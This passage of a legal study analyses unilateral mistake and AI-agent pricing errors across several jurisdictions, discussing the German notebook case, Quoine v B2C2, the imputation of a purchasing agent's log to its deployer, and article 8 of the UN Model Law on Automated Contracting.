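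Mr Justice Aikens held that Statoil's mistake did not release it from this settlement. Both companies had intended to settle for that sum. Statoil accepted it because of the unloading date, but the date was not a term of the agreement. Fortunately for Statoil, the parties later agreed on nearly $540,000, and the judge upheld that agreement.

The usual justification is that each side in a negotiation is responsible for its own information. Statoil could have insisted on a term that made the settlement depend on the unloading date. Cartwright regards the decision as orthodox and accepts that commercial parties can be expected to look after themselves, but doubts that the same should be expected of every buyer and seller. The Principles of European Contract Law instead give a remedy for any known mistake that was fundamental to the decision to contract, with exceptions such as inexcusable mistakes.

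The distinction becomes awkward when software sets the price. Suppose the supplier's list price is €900 and a fault in the system turns it into €90. That is a mistake about a term, as in the printer case. Suppose instead that the supplier has told its agent to charge cost plus 20%, and a faulty feed gives the cost as €75. The agent again quotes €90, but it has applied the supplier's formula correctly, and the mistake is about the cost of the pump. Under *Statoil*, a dealer who knows about the faulty feed might be able to keep the bargain. The supplier would answer that it never intended to sell at €90, whatever the formula produced. It seems wrong for the dealer's rights to depend on this difference, since the dealer sees the same price and has the same reason to doubt it.

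### The €245 notebook and the price of withdrawing

In Germany the supplier may be able to withdraw even if the buyer suspected nothing, as the landlord who mixed up the plot numbers could undo the notice under section 119 of the Civil Code. Lawyers call this avoidance, and it cancels the declaration from the beginning. It does not matter whether the recipient could have recognised the mistake (Ackermann 2013).

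However, German law does not let a person avoid a declaration for every kind of mistake. Rüfner's lecture slides *Einführung in das Zivilrecht I* (2008) distinguish a person who uses the wrong words or figures from one who uses the intended words but misunderstands what they mean. Both can avoid the declaration, because what they declared differs from what they wanted to declare. A mistake about the reasons for making the declaration, called a mistake of motive, is normally not enough. This distinction between mistakes in the declaration and mistakes of motive resembles the English one between mistakes about terms and mistakes about background facts.

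On 26 January 2005, the Federal Court of Justice applied section 119 to an online price. An employee had set the price of a notebook computer at €2,650 in the seller's inventory system, but the software that copied the price to the website mistakenly changed it to €245. A customer ordered at that price, the seller's system accepted automatically, and the notebook was delivered with an invoice for €245. The court nevertheless allowed the seller to avoid the contract, because it treated the software's error the same way as a person's typing error.

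Ackermann agrees with the result but finds a gap in the reasoning. Section 119 refers to a mistake at the moment of the declaration, but the system sent the acceptance without anyone thinking about the price. The court said that the earlier error "continued to operate" in the acceptance. Ackermann explains this as the court in effect attributing to the seller the error affecting the employee who had set the price. A company that divides its work among several people and systems should be in the same position as a trader who does everything personally. It should be able to avoid a contract because of an error if such a trader could, but it should not shift the additional risks of its organisation onto its customers.

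Ackermann's principle helps with the pump supplier's case, although Ackermann was not writing about AI agents. If an employee entered €900 and the system dropped a zero, the case is the same as the notebook case. If the language model made up the €90 because nobody had given it a price, the software had no correct figure to garble. The supplier also created the risk by letting a model set prices, so on Ackermann's reasoning the supplier should probably bear it.

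A 2009 judgment of the Federal Court of Justice supports the same conclusion. A bank issued warrants (securities linked to the price of gold) with a ratio of 1.0 instead of 0.1, which made them ten times as expensive for the bank. One employee forgot to enter a ratio, and people at another firm filled the gap with the ratio for silver, which was the figure they meant to enter. The court considered this a mistake of motive and did not allow the bank to avoid the terms. A model that fills in a missing price with a plausible figure does something very similar.

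The dealer may still not get the pumps at €90, because the recipient's knowledge matters in German law even when section 119 does not apply. In 1998 the same court held that insisting on a contract can be an abuse of rights if the recipient knew of the other side's miscalculation and performance would be intolerable for that side.

A supplier that wants to avoid the contract must act without undue delay once it discovers the mistake, but it does not need to use legal language. According to the reasoning recorded in OLG Düsseldorf, a dispute about an online price, the retailer did enough by using the word "cancel" and referring to a "system error".

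The supplier must also make sure that its systems stop selling. The insurer ARAG (2024) summarises a Frankfurt case in which a shop offered smartphones at €92 instead of €928. The shop noticed and corrected the error soon after a customer ordered several, but it still sent him the free headphones included with the phones. As heise online's *Price error* reports, the shop cancelled the order, the buyer sued, and the Higher Regional Court ruled for the buyer. The shop had accepted the whole order, including the phones, by sending the headphones. An AI agent that keeps sending delivery updates after a manager has spotted the wrong price could likewise bind its deployer to the sale.

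If the supplier avoids the contract, it owes the buyer reliance damages under section 122, up to the value of the contract to the buyer. Suppose the property manager, who knew nothing about pump prices, had booked fitters and must now pay them €2,000 for cancelling. The supplier owes the €2,000 but not the roughly €81,000 the manager would have saved on the pumps.

The claim fails if the manager should have known of the mistake, and evidence of his loss sometimes also shows that he should have known. If he says he turned down another supplier's offer at €850 because of the €90 quotation, he shows that he lost a good alternative, but also that he knew what such a pump normally costs.

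### The American rule beside the others

Like the Restatement of Agency, the Restatement (Second) of Contracts summarises American law without binding the courts. It deals with unilateral mistakes in section 153. The mistake must concern a basic assumption on which the party made the contract, and it must have a material adverse effect on that party's side of the exchange. The contract is then voidable in any of these situations:

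- the other party had reason to know of the mistake;
- the other party's fault caused it;
- enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair.

A "basic assumption" can be a background fact, so an American court might have judged Dreyfus's silence more harshly than Aikens did. The rule about fault would apply to a customer who manipulates an agent into quoting a ridiculous price. The rule about unconscionable results can help a seller even against an innocent buyer. In *Donovan v RRL Corporation* (2001), the Supreme Court of California released a car dealer from a newspaper advertisement that offered a used Jaguar at $25,995 instead of $37,995, although the buyer had no reason to know of the error.

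Section 153 does not help a party that bears the risk of the mistake. Under section 154, a party bears that risk if it knew its information was limited but treated it as sufficient. That could be a serious obstacle for a supplier that let an agent quote prices without giving it a price list, because the supplier knew that it did not know what the agent would charge.

| Legal system | What the recipient must know | What follows |
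|---|---|---|
| Singapore, common law | Actual knowledge of a fundamental mistake about a term, including wilful blindness | Void |
| Singapore, equity | Constructive knowledge, together with improper conduct such as hiding a suspicion | Voidable, on conditions the court can set |
| England | Actual or constructive knowledge of a mistake about a term | Void |
| Canada | Actual or constructive knowledge of a fundamental mistake | Voidable |
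| Germany | Nothing, if section 119 covers the mistake | Voidable; the mistaken party pays reliance damages unless the recipient knew or should have known |
| United States, Restatement | Reason to know of the mistake, or nothing if enforcement would be unconscionable | Voidable, unless the mistaken party bears the risk |

### A bargain that looks like a promotion

A seller may intend a price that looks absurd. The printer buyers argued that shops sell goods very cheaply to clear stock or old models, especially online, so a low price does not prove a mistake. This is right in general, and the Singapore High Court called bargain hunting "perfectly legitimate". It thought a reasonable buyer would ask whether the goods were faulty or the price was part of "some spectacular promotional exercise".

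The argument failed on the facts. Digilandmall marked its promotions with a "P" in a yellow circle, and the printer had no such mark. The friends' plan to resell hundreds of printers also made little sense if they believed the model was out of date. Rajah accepted that someone buying for personal use might be in a different position. The appeal judges treated haste and the hope of profit only as evidence of knowledge, not as proof. Even a very large gap between the price and the market rate does not always prove knowledge. It did not in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), where computer programs traded with each other at about 250 times the market rate.

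Suppose the pump supplier's agent writes, "Clearance offer, this week only: €90 per pump." If the dealer honestly believes this explanation for the price, a Singapore court has no basis for declaring the contract void, because the dealer did not actually know of the mistake. It also has no basis for relief in equity, because the dealer was not hiding a suspicion. An English or American court would also ask whether the dealer should have realized that the explanation was false. A 90% discount on a current model is surprising, but suppliers do occasionally clear a warehouse at a loss.

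With an AI agent, the source of the explanation matters. If the supplier's website announces the clearance, somebody probably decided on it, but if the word "clearance" appears only in the chat, the language model may have made it up along with the price. The explanation is weaker still if the dealer asked, "Is this a clearance price?" and the agent agreed. A dealer who still has doubts after that exchange, and does not raise them with the supplier's staff, should not be able to rely on the agent's answer as proof of good faith.

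If there was no mention of a clearance, the two buyers of the 100 pumps are in very different positions. The property manager has no reason to suspect a mistake, so the manager can enforce the €90 price in Singapore and probably in England. In Germany, the supplier can withdraw if section 119 covers its mistake, but it has to pay for the cancelled fitters. In the United States, the supplier would have to argue that selling pumps worth about €90,000 for €9,000 is unconscionable, and the manager would reply that a company that lets software set its prices has accepted the risk.

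The dealer would probably lose in England and, if the supplier does not bear the risk of the mistake, in the United States, because last week's price of €850 gave the dealer enough reason to realise that something was wrong. In Singapore the supplier would have to prove that the dealer knew of the mistake or suspected it and kept quiet, but a midnight order for 100 pumps at about a tenth of the usual price would be strong evidence of that. In Germany the dealer would get no compensation if the supplier avoided the contract.

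Accepting the offer could even leave the dealer worse off than before. If the dealer knows that the supplier sells only at its list price of €900, a German court may read the quotation as an offer at €900. Cartwright notes that in England, too, the mistaken party may sometimes be able to hold the other side to the terms it intended. The dealer would then owe €90,000 for the pumps instead of the €9,000 it hoped to pay.

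## Whose knowledge counts when both sides use machines

The rules on snapping up mostly depend on what the buyer knew or should have known when the contract was made. When a dealer writes "agreed" at midnight, a court can try to find out what the dealer knew about pump prices. But if the dealer leaves purchasing to software, the software could accept the supplier's €90 quotation within a second, while everyone at both companies is asleep. If nobody at the buyer's company knew there was a contract, a court first has to decide whose knowledge to examine.

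The Singapore courts faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2*, a dispute about trades that computer programs made at about 250 times the market rate. In 2020 the Court of Appeal upheld the trades by four votes to one. As far as the majority knew, nobody had previously raised the defence of unilateral mistake in a case about algorithmic trading.

### The empty order book

Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore where customers traded cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. It was also the exchange's main market maker, constantly posting offers to buy and sell so that customers could always find someone to trade with. Its chief technical officer estimated that it accounted for about 98% of market-making trades. Its "Quoter Program" fetched prices from other exchanges and used them to set Quoine's orders.

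On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed the passwords for several critical systems but forgot to make the matching changes to the Quoter Program. The program could no longer read outside prices, so it stopped posting new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Nobody received a warning, because the setting that should have triggered one was switched off. Over the next six days the order book became almost empty.

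Two customers, the trading firm Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. To check whether they could repay it, the exchange's software continually calculated what the ether would cost at the prices then in the order book. With so few orders left, the cost appeared to rise sharply. The software flagged both customers as at risk of not repaying and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price.

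That price came from B2C2, an English company that also traded by computer. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost all of its software. The software normally calculated prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange and could not run if there were no orders, so Boonen had programmed a fallback, or "deep price", for selling ether. He first set it very high, then reduced it to 50 bitcoin per ether and finally to 10. The market rate in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin.

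Around midnight on 19 April, B2C2 sold the two customers about 309 ether in 13 trades, at or just under 10 bitcoin each. It received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate. Pulsar owned only about 13.5 bitcoin, but the exchange's software did not check this and sold about 3,000 on its behalf. The next day Quoine cancelled the trades and took the bitcoin back from B2C2's account.

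B2C2 sued for breach of contract because Quoine's terms made filled orders "irreversible". Quoine replied that a risk statement on its website allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that this statement was not part of the contract. Quoine therefore had to rely on the law of mistake. Since the trades were contracts between B2C2 and the two customers, Quoine argued that the customers had been mistaken about the price and that B2C2 had known this or should have known.

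### What the programmer knew

The majority first asked how the programs had made contracts. Neither B2C2 nor the customers knew in advance that these trades would happen or at what price, but both had been content to abide by whatever the programs did within their programmed limits. The judges compared this with a 2007 English case in which software issued insurance policies that bound insurers who did not yet know about them.

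Both programs were deterministic, so they could do only what somebody had programmed them to do. The majority therefore traced a program's output back to its programmer's state of mind. Simon Thorley, the trial judge, had explained the idea with a kitchen blender, where the relevant intention is that of the person who put in the ingredients and switched it on. For trading software, it is the intention of the person who made it work the way it did, even if that person finished the job long before the trade.

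The majority extended the relevant period from the time of programming to the time the contract was formed. A programmer might suspect nothing while writing the code, later learn that the other side is making a mistake, and leave the program running to profit from it. The judges thought it would be wrong to ignore that knowledge.

No programmer could have foreseen Quoine's particular oversight with the passwords, so the majority asked about a type of mistake. It asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a party acting under a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he was acting to take advantage of that mistake.

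Boonen did not know of the other side's mistake. To know of it, he would have had to foresee what the majority called "a perfect storm of events". Thorley had accepted that Boonen chose the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen knew that the order book might become empty but thought a trade at that price unlikely. He had not considered that the exchange might automatically buy ether for customers who had borrowed it.

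The answer to the majority's question will rarely be yes. Suppose the pump dealer writes a simple program that searches suppliers' websites every night and buys whatever costs 90% less than usual. Most of these prices will be errors, but a few will be genuine clearance offers. Because a supplier who isn't mistaken might also sell at such a price, the dealer could keep every bargain. But the majority also considered it sufficient knowledge for a programmer to realise that a mistake *might* arise and design the algorithm to exploit it. The dealer would lose on that wording. The looser version seems better, because this dealer is looking for errors and only puts up with the occasional genuine discount.

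Even if Boonen had known more, Quoine would have had a problem at common law, because the majority found no mistake about a term of the contract. Thorley had thought the customers were mistaken about the price. The majority disagreed, because both sides' programs had worked as intended and 10 bitcoin was the price B2C2 had programmed. The customers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would not break down. The judges compared them to people who accept an offer because a third person has told them something false. If the person making the offer had nothing to do with the falsehood, the contract stands. They also cited *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus*, where one side misread the date on which a ship had finished unloading.

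The majority said this finding might have been enough to decide the case at common law. They needed the test of the programmer's knowledge mainly for the claim in equity, because they left open whether equity can also help with mistakes about background facts. Later courts may therefore feel freer to adjust the test than its prominence in the judgment suggests.

### "Major Quoine database breakdown"

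Quoine had proposed a different test, in which the court would imagine the two sides meeting on the floor of an exchange just before the trades and ask what they would have known and agreed. The majority called this "wholly artificial". The parties had chosen to trade without any such meeting and had not bargained for a right to review the results, and the judges saw no reason to give them one.

Lord Mance, the dissenting judge, accepted that the programs had made contracts and that there was no mistake about a term, but he would have set the trades aside in equity. In his view, a court should ask what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of these trades and the state of the market, and the only possible answer was that something had gone badly wrong.

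B2C2 had given this answer itself at 6.15 the next morning, when Boonen emailed Quoine's support team under the heading "Major Quoine database breakdown" and asked them to call urgently. Thorley had not mentioned the email in his judgment. The majority gave it little weight because it showed only what Boonen thought after the trades, and added that someone who had planned to exploit such a breakdown would hardly have reacted like this. That is a fair point in Boonen's defence, but Mance was not accusing him of planning anything. Mance took the email to show what B2C2 would have realised at midnight if anybody there had been watching.

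Mance objects mainly that the programmer test leaves out the circumstances that reveal a mistake. The hare-skin buyer knew the trade and the market when he accepted. A programmer who sets a price months in advance has no such information about the eventual sale. He would fail the majority's test only if he could foresee the future or had believed from the start that no trade at his price could be genuine. Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and wrote that traders do not submit to them unconditionally.

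Quoine's carelessness did not change his mind. He pointed out that the same breakdown could have happened if a mouse had eaten through a cable or a mechanical digger had cut it. He also thought it unconscionable for a party to keep the profit once the error was obvious, even if that party had done nothing to cause it. He cited an English judgment of his own about a man who bought a car and, through the seller's mistake, also received its valuable personalised number plate. The buyer knew he had not paid for the plate but refused to return it, and the court held that he had been unjustly enriched.

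### Certainty and justice

Mance quoted Lord Mansfield, the eighteenth-century judge, on both sides of the argument. In 1774 Mansfield said that in commerce it matters more that a rule is certain than which rule it is, because traders then know where they stand. In 1768 he had said that judges should do "substantial justice", especially in commercial cases.

Certainty had practical value here because a market maker cannot safely keep trading if it cannot rely on the trades it has already made. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had already resold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Quoine could also have written a clear right of cancellation into its terms, and a court that let it cancel anyway would in effect have added the clause Quoine left out. This is a good argument against Quoine, but a weaker one against Pulsar and Tomita, who did not write the terms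 and could not have repaired the Quoter Program.

However, Mance's test would have created little uncertainty in this case. It is easier to see that a price 250 times the market rate is wrong than to reconstruct what a programmer was thinking a year earlier. Smaller differences, such as twice the usual price during a market panic, would be harder to judge. But Mance would intervene only if a reasonable trader could see no explanation except a fundamental error, so most of these trades would stand. He would also protect third parties who had bought in good faith.

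The majority's dislike of imaginary meetings also contrasts with how courts interpret automated messages. In the German airline case, the court relied on an imaginary reader at the airline. If a court can imagine a reader to decide what a message means, it should also be able to imagine one to decide whether the message's price is an obvious error.

The majority's better argument in *Quoine* is that the parties had agreed to irreversible automated trading, but that agreement is specific to the exchange. A pump supplier and a dealer whose agents first interact on the supplier's website have made no such agreement, so a court could follow *Quoine* on trading platforms without applying all of it to the supplier and dealer.

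### Does using software mean accepting its mistakes?

In a 2019 blog post on Thorley's decision, Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik warned that anyone could escape the rules on unilateral mistake by buying through a program. A company that does not know its software has made a contract cannot know at that moment that the other side is mistaken, "however egregious" the mistake is. Low and Mik did not think that looking to the programmer's knowledge instead solved this, because a programmer cannot know of a mistake that has not yet been made. The Singapore Court of Appeal quotes from their post.

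The majority answered that the programmer only has to know of the type of mistake. This deals with the Nostradamus objection but only partly with the strange result. Many programmers will never have thought about other people's pricing errors, so they and the companies that use their programs will pass the test. A human buyer who sees the price does not get this protection.

*I, Contract* (Giancaspro, 2022) considers the problem from the perspective of the party whose software went wrong. It distinguishes a software error from an unwelcome "decision", which is within the AI's instructions but which no sensible person would have made. For example, a coffee machine instructed to order only as much coffee as necessary orders twice the usual amount because it predicts that its owner will drink more during the stressful holiday season.

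Giancaspro thinks the owner usually cannot plead mistake, because the owner knew the machine could make decisions and accepted the risk of bad ones. Under section 154 of the American Restatement of Contracts, the owner was "consciously ignorant" of what the machine might do. The owner can instead take precautions, such as a limit on purchases or a clause on who bears the cost of odd decisions.

This is convincing for an innocent coffee supplier who simply received an order, but it goes too far if the supplier recognised the order as an error. Giancaspro argues that both sides knew what the software was capable of, so the other party's knowledge of the "mistake" can usually be assumed and benefiting from it is not improper. But knowing that an agent can make errors is different from knowing that it has just made one. A company that employs a sales clerk also knows that clerks make slips, and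 the hare-skin sellers were still not bound by theirs. By using an AI agent, the pump supplier accepts that it will sometimes sell too cheaply, but not obviously that buyers may take advantage of quotations they recognise as wrong.

Vincent Ooi, another legal scholar, has proposed a rule that respects this difference. *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting* (Cheong and Zou, 2025) describes the rule as making the deployer bear the risk that its software fails, except where it would be unreasonable for the other side to exploit an obvious mistake. Ooi considers this compatible with the result in *Quoine*. When the other side is also a machine, a court must still decide to whom the mistake has to be obvious.

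### When the agent is not deterministic

The majority repeatedly emphasised that B2C2's software was deterministic. Cheong and Zou explain that this matters because what a deterministic program does is directly linked to what its programmer intended. A machine-learning system may respond to new situations in ways its developers did not foresee. The company that deploys it often has no access to the code or the training data, and might not understand them if it did. Thorley had expected the law to develop further for computers that could be said to have "a mind of [their] own".

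It is unclear who counts as the programmer of a purchasing agent built on a language model. The AI company that trained the model has probably never heard of the pump dealer. The closest equivalent to Boonen is the person at the dealer's company who wrote the agent's instructions. But Boonen programmed the number 10, and B2C2's software sold at that number. If the dealer's purchasing manager instead writes "buy pumps when the price is good", the model has to determine whether a quotation of €90 is good, and the manager has formed no view on that price.

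In *Making Mistakes with Machines*, Dhanoa (2021) says that the Singapore courts reached the right result but should not have considered only the programmer's knowledge. According to Cheong and Zou, Dhanoa compares the programmer to a lawyer and the contracting party to the client, and would focus on what the client knew. That focus makes sense for a company that picks a ready-made tool, since its choice of tool and settings may reveal more than the thoughts of a distant developer. The comparison with lawyers is awkward, though, because the law generally treats clients as knowing what their lawyers learn while acting for them.

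Part of the majority's reasoning still applies to language models. They counted the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm" as well as the programmer's, up to the time of the contract. If the purchasing manager hears on Tuesday that the supplier's agent is dropping digits, and leaves the purchasing agent running overnight to profit from it, the manager's knowledge counts however the agent works. But a court can no longer infer a programmer's state of mind from the software's output.

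Cheong and Zou would ask instead what the deployer should have known about the risks of the system as a whole. They mainly want to use the law on unconscionable conduct to protect customers who face opaque systems, but one of their examples also fits a buyer that exploits errors. In *Productivity Partners* (2024), a college removed two enrolment controls that had reduced the risk of unsuitable students staying enrolled and running up debts to the government. The High Court of Australia held that running the enrolment process without these controls was unconscionable, because the college knew of the risks. One judge inferred from the changed system that the college intended to increase its profits through such enrolments.

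Cheong and Zou suggest that courts could apply the same reasoning to a company that removes checks for algorithmic errors. The Australian statute covers buying as well as selling. If the pump dealer's agent originally stopped and asked a person whenever a price looked wrong, and the dealer switched off that check because suppliers' mistakes were profitable, the change would be good evidence of the dealer's intentions. But most deployers will never have had such a check, and leaving one out is weaker evidence of intent than removing it.

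### A note in the buyer's log

Suppose the dealer's purchasing agent runs on a language model and can read old invoices. The supplier's list price is €900 per pump, but a fault drops a digit, and at 2 a.m. the supplier's agent quotes €90. The supplier has therefore made a mistake about a term. The dealer's agent writes in its log, "Last order was €850. This looks like a pricing error. Within budget, so accepting", and orders 100 pumps. The purchasing manager reads the log at 9 a.m.

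Neither the model's developer nor the purchasing manager knew about the quotation. The manager was asleep and had told the agent only to stay within the budget. If these are the only people whose knowledge counts, the dealer gets €90,000 worth of pumps for €9,000, even though its own system recorded the mistake before accepting.

Agency law offers a way to take the log into account. If a human representative knows a fact that matters to the task, the law generally treats the principal, the person represented, as knowing it too, a rule lawyers call imputation. The main exception is for representatives who act against the principal's interests, such as a clerk defrauding the employer. Under section 166 of the German Civil Code, the representative's knowledge also counts when the effect of a declaration depends on what somebody knew. The Singapore courts reasoned similarly about the printer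 buyer who had left his purchase to his brother.

If a human purchasing clerk had written the same note, the dealer would clearly lose, because the clerk knew of the mistake, the knowledge concerned the purchase, and the clerk was acting for the dealer. The best argument for imputing the agent's note to the dealer is that replacing the clerk with software should not give the dealer a right to snap up mistakes. A dealer who wants the benefit of the agent's acceptance can also hardly disown what the agent recorded a moment earlier.

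A court can apply the rule on imputation to an AI agent without treating the software as a representative in every other respect. This answers the objection that American law treats an AI agent as a tool, which cannot know anything. Cheong and Zou also report a warning by Jeannie Paterson and Elise Bant that calling algorithms agents could shield businesses from liability for unexpected results, but borrowing only the imputation rule makes the business responsible for more.

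A court also does not have to decide whether a language model knows anything, because the note is a record in the dealer's own system and existed before the contract. An unread letter can already take effect in German law, so holding a company responsible for a warning that its own purchasing system recorded would not be a large step.

A cautious agent may also write such warnings too often. Suppose it notes "possible pricing error" beside 400 of 10,000 purchases, and 20 of those prices are errors. Only 5% of the warnings are right, so a court should not treat the phrase alone as knowledge of an error. The note about the pumps is better evidence because it gives a reason that anyone can check, the €850 price on the last order.

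Imputation could also encourage dealers to stop keeping logs. If a dealer instructs its agent never to record doubts about a price, a court could treat this as wilful blindness. But an agent may record nothing because nobody asked it to compare prices. The system would then still contain the old invoices, but no note to impute.

Mance's test deals better with this case. Under it, a court would ask what a reasonable dealer who knew about the quotation and the market would have thought, and the answer would be the same with or without the log. If there is a note, it confirms the answer, as Boonen's email did. For a court that follows the majority, the note is also better evidence than the email, because it came just before the contract and the email came six hours after the trades.

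For this dealer, the possible sources of knowledge lead to the following results:

| Whose knowledge counts | The log calls the price an error | The log contains no comment |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | The sale stands | The sale stands |
| The purchasing manager | The sale stands, unless the manager set up the agent to exploit errors | The same |
| The purchasing agent, by imputation | The supplier can escape | The sale probably stands |
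| A reasonable trader who knows the circumstances (Mance) | The supplier can escape | The supplier can escape |

The property manager's case is different, because the manager does not know what pumps cost. If the manager's agent has looked up five other suppliers and found prices around €900, imputation puts the manager in the same position as a buyer who did that research personally. This seems fair, since the manager also benefits when the agent's research leads to a good price. If the agent did no research, there is nothing to impute. Mance's test then needs some adjustment, because he had in mind professional traders on an exchange, who all know the market. A court should not attribute a dealer's experience to a first-time pump buyer merely because the buyer used software.

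The most sensible approach is probably to combine imputation with Mance's test. A court would ask what a reasonable person in the buyer's position would have realised from the information the buyer and its agent had. The log would be evidence of that information, but the answer would not depend on whether the agent commented on it. This would be a fairly small step in England and under the American Restatement, where constructive knowledge can already be enough, but a larger one in Singapore, because the majority there refused to imagine a human reviewing an automated trade.

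Even then, the buyer's knowledge helps the supplier only if the supplier made a mistake about a term. If the supplier's language model made up the €90, rather than a fault dropping a digit, Giancaspro would call this an unwelcome decision. A court that follows the *Quoine* majority may then find no mistake about a term, whatever the dealer's agent wrote in its log. Article 8 of the UN Model Law, where a state enacts it, deals with unexpected actions of this kind.

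## The United Nations rule on unexpected actions by automated systems

If the supplier's language model invented the €90 price, nobody at the company held a false belief about that price, and the supplier may have no mistake to plead. Article 8 of the UN Model Law on Automated Contracting does not require one. Under its first paragraph, a recipient "is not entitled to rely" on an automated system's action if, in the light of all the circumstances:

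- the deployer "could not reasonably have expected the action"; and
- the recipient knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the deployer did not expect it.

UNCITRAL's official guide starts from the principle that a party using an automated system in trade bears the risk of what the system produces. Article 8 is an exception that applies only if both conditions hold and the parties have not agreed otherwise.

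An "action" is the system's output, such as a quotation, not the individual steps the software took to produce it. It can occur at any stage of the dealing, so if the supplier's agent tells the dealer to ignore an unpaid invoice for €85,000, article 8 covers that message as well as the quotation. Depending on what the agent did, the deployer can use the article to deny that a contract exists, to deny that it includes a certain term, or to defend against a claim for breach. The article covers systems that work as designed, as well as programming errors, transmission errors and interference by outsiders. It does not cover a customer's own typing errors, which a separate UN convention deals with.

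### What the deployer could have expected

The condition about the deployer is objective, so what the supplier's managers actually expected does not matter. A court looks at the circumstances of the particular action at the time the system carried it out. The guide mentions the nature and purpose of the contract, the type of transaction, trade usages and the parties' established practices. The supplier and the dealer had agreed on €850 for the same pump a week earlier, so the supplier had little reason to expect a quotation of €90. Information about how the system works may also be relevant, but according to the guide, the deployer may not understand it well enough for it to be decisive.

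The test applies at the time of the action, so later events do not make an ordinary sale unexpected. If the agent sells at €850 on Monday and steel prices double on Tuesday, the supplier may regret the sale, but it could well have expected the agent to make it.

### What the recipient should have known

It is enough that a reasonable person in the recipient's situation would have known that the deployer did not expect the action. The recipient does not have to know what went wrong or what the right price was.

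It is less clear when the recipient must have had this knowledge. UNCITRAL's (2024) report on the session that adopted the Model Law records the view that the rule concerns the parties' expectations at the time of the action. Suppose the property manager receives the quotation on Monday, learns on Tuesday that such pumps cost about €900, and accepts on Wednesday. If only Monday's knowledge counted, the manager could take advantage of a price that was by then an obvious error. The article's wording allows a court to consider instead what the manager knew when accepting, and a court should do so because that is when the manager first relied on the quotation.

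The article also leaves open what a company should have known if its own software accepted the offer overnight. UNCITRAL's *Report of Working Group IV (Electronic Commerce)* (2022) records that delegates noted automated systems can process far more data than people, which could affect what a party "knows". This is an argument for taking into account the old invoices that a purchasing agent can search, but the final text does not mention this point.

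Article 8 also does not assign the burden of proof, which the guide leaves to national law. A court would probably place it on the supplier, because the supplier is trying to avoid being bound by its own agent's quotation. The supplier can use its settings, test results and past quotations to show what it could have expected. It will find it harder to prove what the buyer should have known, because the buyer holds much of that evidence.

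### Why the article is optional

Article 8 is in square brackets, with a footnote marking it as an option for states that want a specific provision on unexpected actions. UNCITRAL reports that some delegates wanted to delete it. They considered it unworkable and feared it would upset fundamental principles of contract law. They also thought it would add little for businesses, which ordinarily deal with unexpected actions in their own agreements. Others thought it would make the law more certain and increase confidence in automated systems. The delegates kept it as an option because various jurisdictions still did not accept its principle.

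Another objection is that article 8 treats software differently from people. UNCITRAL's texts usually aim to apply the same contract law whatever medium the parties use, and the guide says that this article departs from that approach. This could matter in Singapore, where a buyer who carelessly fails to notice an employee's pricing error can still hold the seller to the price. If Singapore enacted article 8, the same buyer might not be able to do so when an AI agent made the error. It is hard to see why a company should get more protection because it chose to let software set its prices.

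There is no sign yet that any state has enacted article 8. UNCITRAL's (2025) overview of enactments, issued on 22 September 2025, has no column for this Model Law, so it lists no enactments, but that does not prove there were none. In the same month the Commonwealth adopted a model law on digital trade. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* explains that the Commonwealth law should help member states adopt UNCITRAL's newer model laws, including the one on automated contracting. But a state can adopt that one without article 8.

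### How it differs from the law of mistake

According to UNCITRAL, Lord Mance's dissent in *Quoine v B2C2* inspired article 8. Under the article, a court does not have to find a person who was mistaken or ask whether the program failed.

Article 8 also avoids the awkward distinction between mistakes about terms and mistakes about background facts. The same two questions apply whether the supplier's system dropped a digit, applied the right formula to a wrong cost or made the price up.

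The article might not have changed the result in *Quoine*. The two customers could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market rate, and any trader who saw the sales would have known that. But nobody at B2C2 saw them until the morning, so a court would still have to decide whether to judge B2C2 as if someone had been watching. The exchange's terms also made filled orders irreversible. B2C2 could have argued that this was an agreement to exclude article 8, since the guide accepts that a platform's rules can allocate such risks.

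Unlike the German right to withdraw for mistake, article 8 never helps the deployer against an innocent recipient. However, its second paragraph preserves other rules of law, so the supplier can still use the law of mistake where that is more generous. The article stops the recipient from asserting rights based on the action, but it does not make the contract void or voidable. It also does not address the position of a builder who has already bought the pumps from the dealer.

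### Can an unpredictable agent surprise its deployer?

A supplier's knowledge that its agent might invent a price does not by itself mean that it could have expected the €90 quotation. The dealer could argue that a company can expect whatever it knows may happen. But anyone who deploys a language model knows that it will occasionally produce something absurd, so this argument would defeat almost every claim about a language model. That cannot be right, because UNCITRAL explains that article 8 is mainly about non-deterministic AI systems and that unpredictability is their distinguishing feature.

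The opposite reading is just as bad, because it would let the supplier escape any sale it regretted. If the supplier "expects" only the quotations that somebody there has in mind beforehand, it expects none of its agent's quotations, including the ordinary one at €850. The dealer knows that nobody at the supplier had that quotation in mind, so both conditions would hold.

One way between these extremes is to distinguish expecting something from foreseeing it. A homeowner can foresee that a pipe may burst without expecting it to burst tonight. UNCITRAL records a suggestion to base the rule on what the parties might reasonably "foresee", but the final text uses "expected". If the agent quotes €90 by mistake in ten out of 10,000 conversations, the supplier can foresee a few such quotations a year but does not expect one in any particular conversation. However, probability cannot be the only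 test. An agent that haggles to the cent might quote €847.13 only once. That price would be rarer than €90, yet nobody would let the supplier disown it.

The size of the deviation matters too. Delegates described an action as unexpected if the party, had it known of the action from the outset, would have refused the contract or accepted it only on fundamentally different terms. This description, which the guide repeats, covers a sale at €90 but not one at €847.13. However, it gives too much protection to a supplier that told its agent to close every sale at whatever price the customer would pay. That supplier might have refused to sell at €90 if asked, but it had instructed its agent to accept such a price.

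Under a stricter reading, the test would be what a deployer could have expected after taking reasonable precautions. A supplier that connected its agent to a price database and blocked every price below €800 could not have expected a quote of €90. But a supplier could have expected invented prices if it gave the agent no price list or if the agent had quoted €90 the week before. This reading is close to Giancaspro's view that people who use such software accept the risk of its bad decisions, and it would encourage deployers to install checks.

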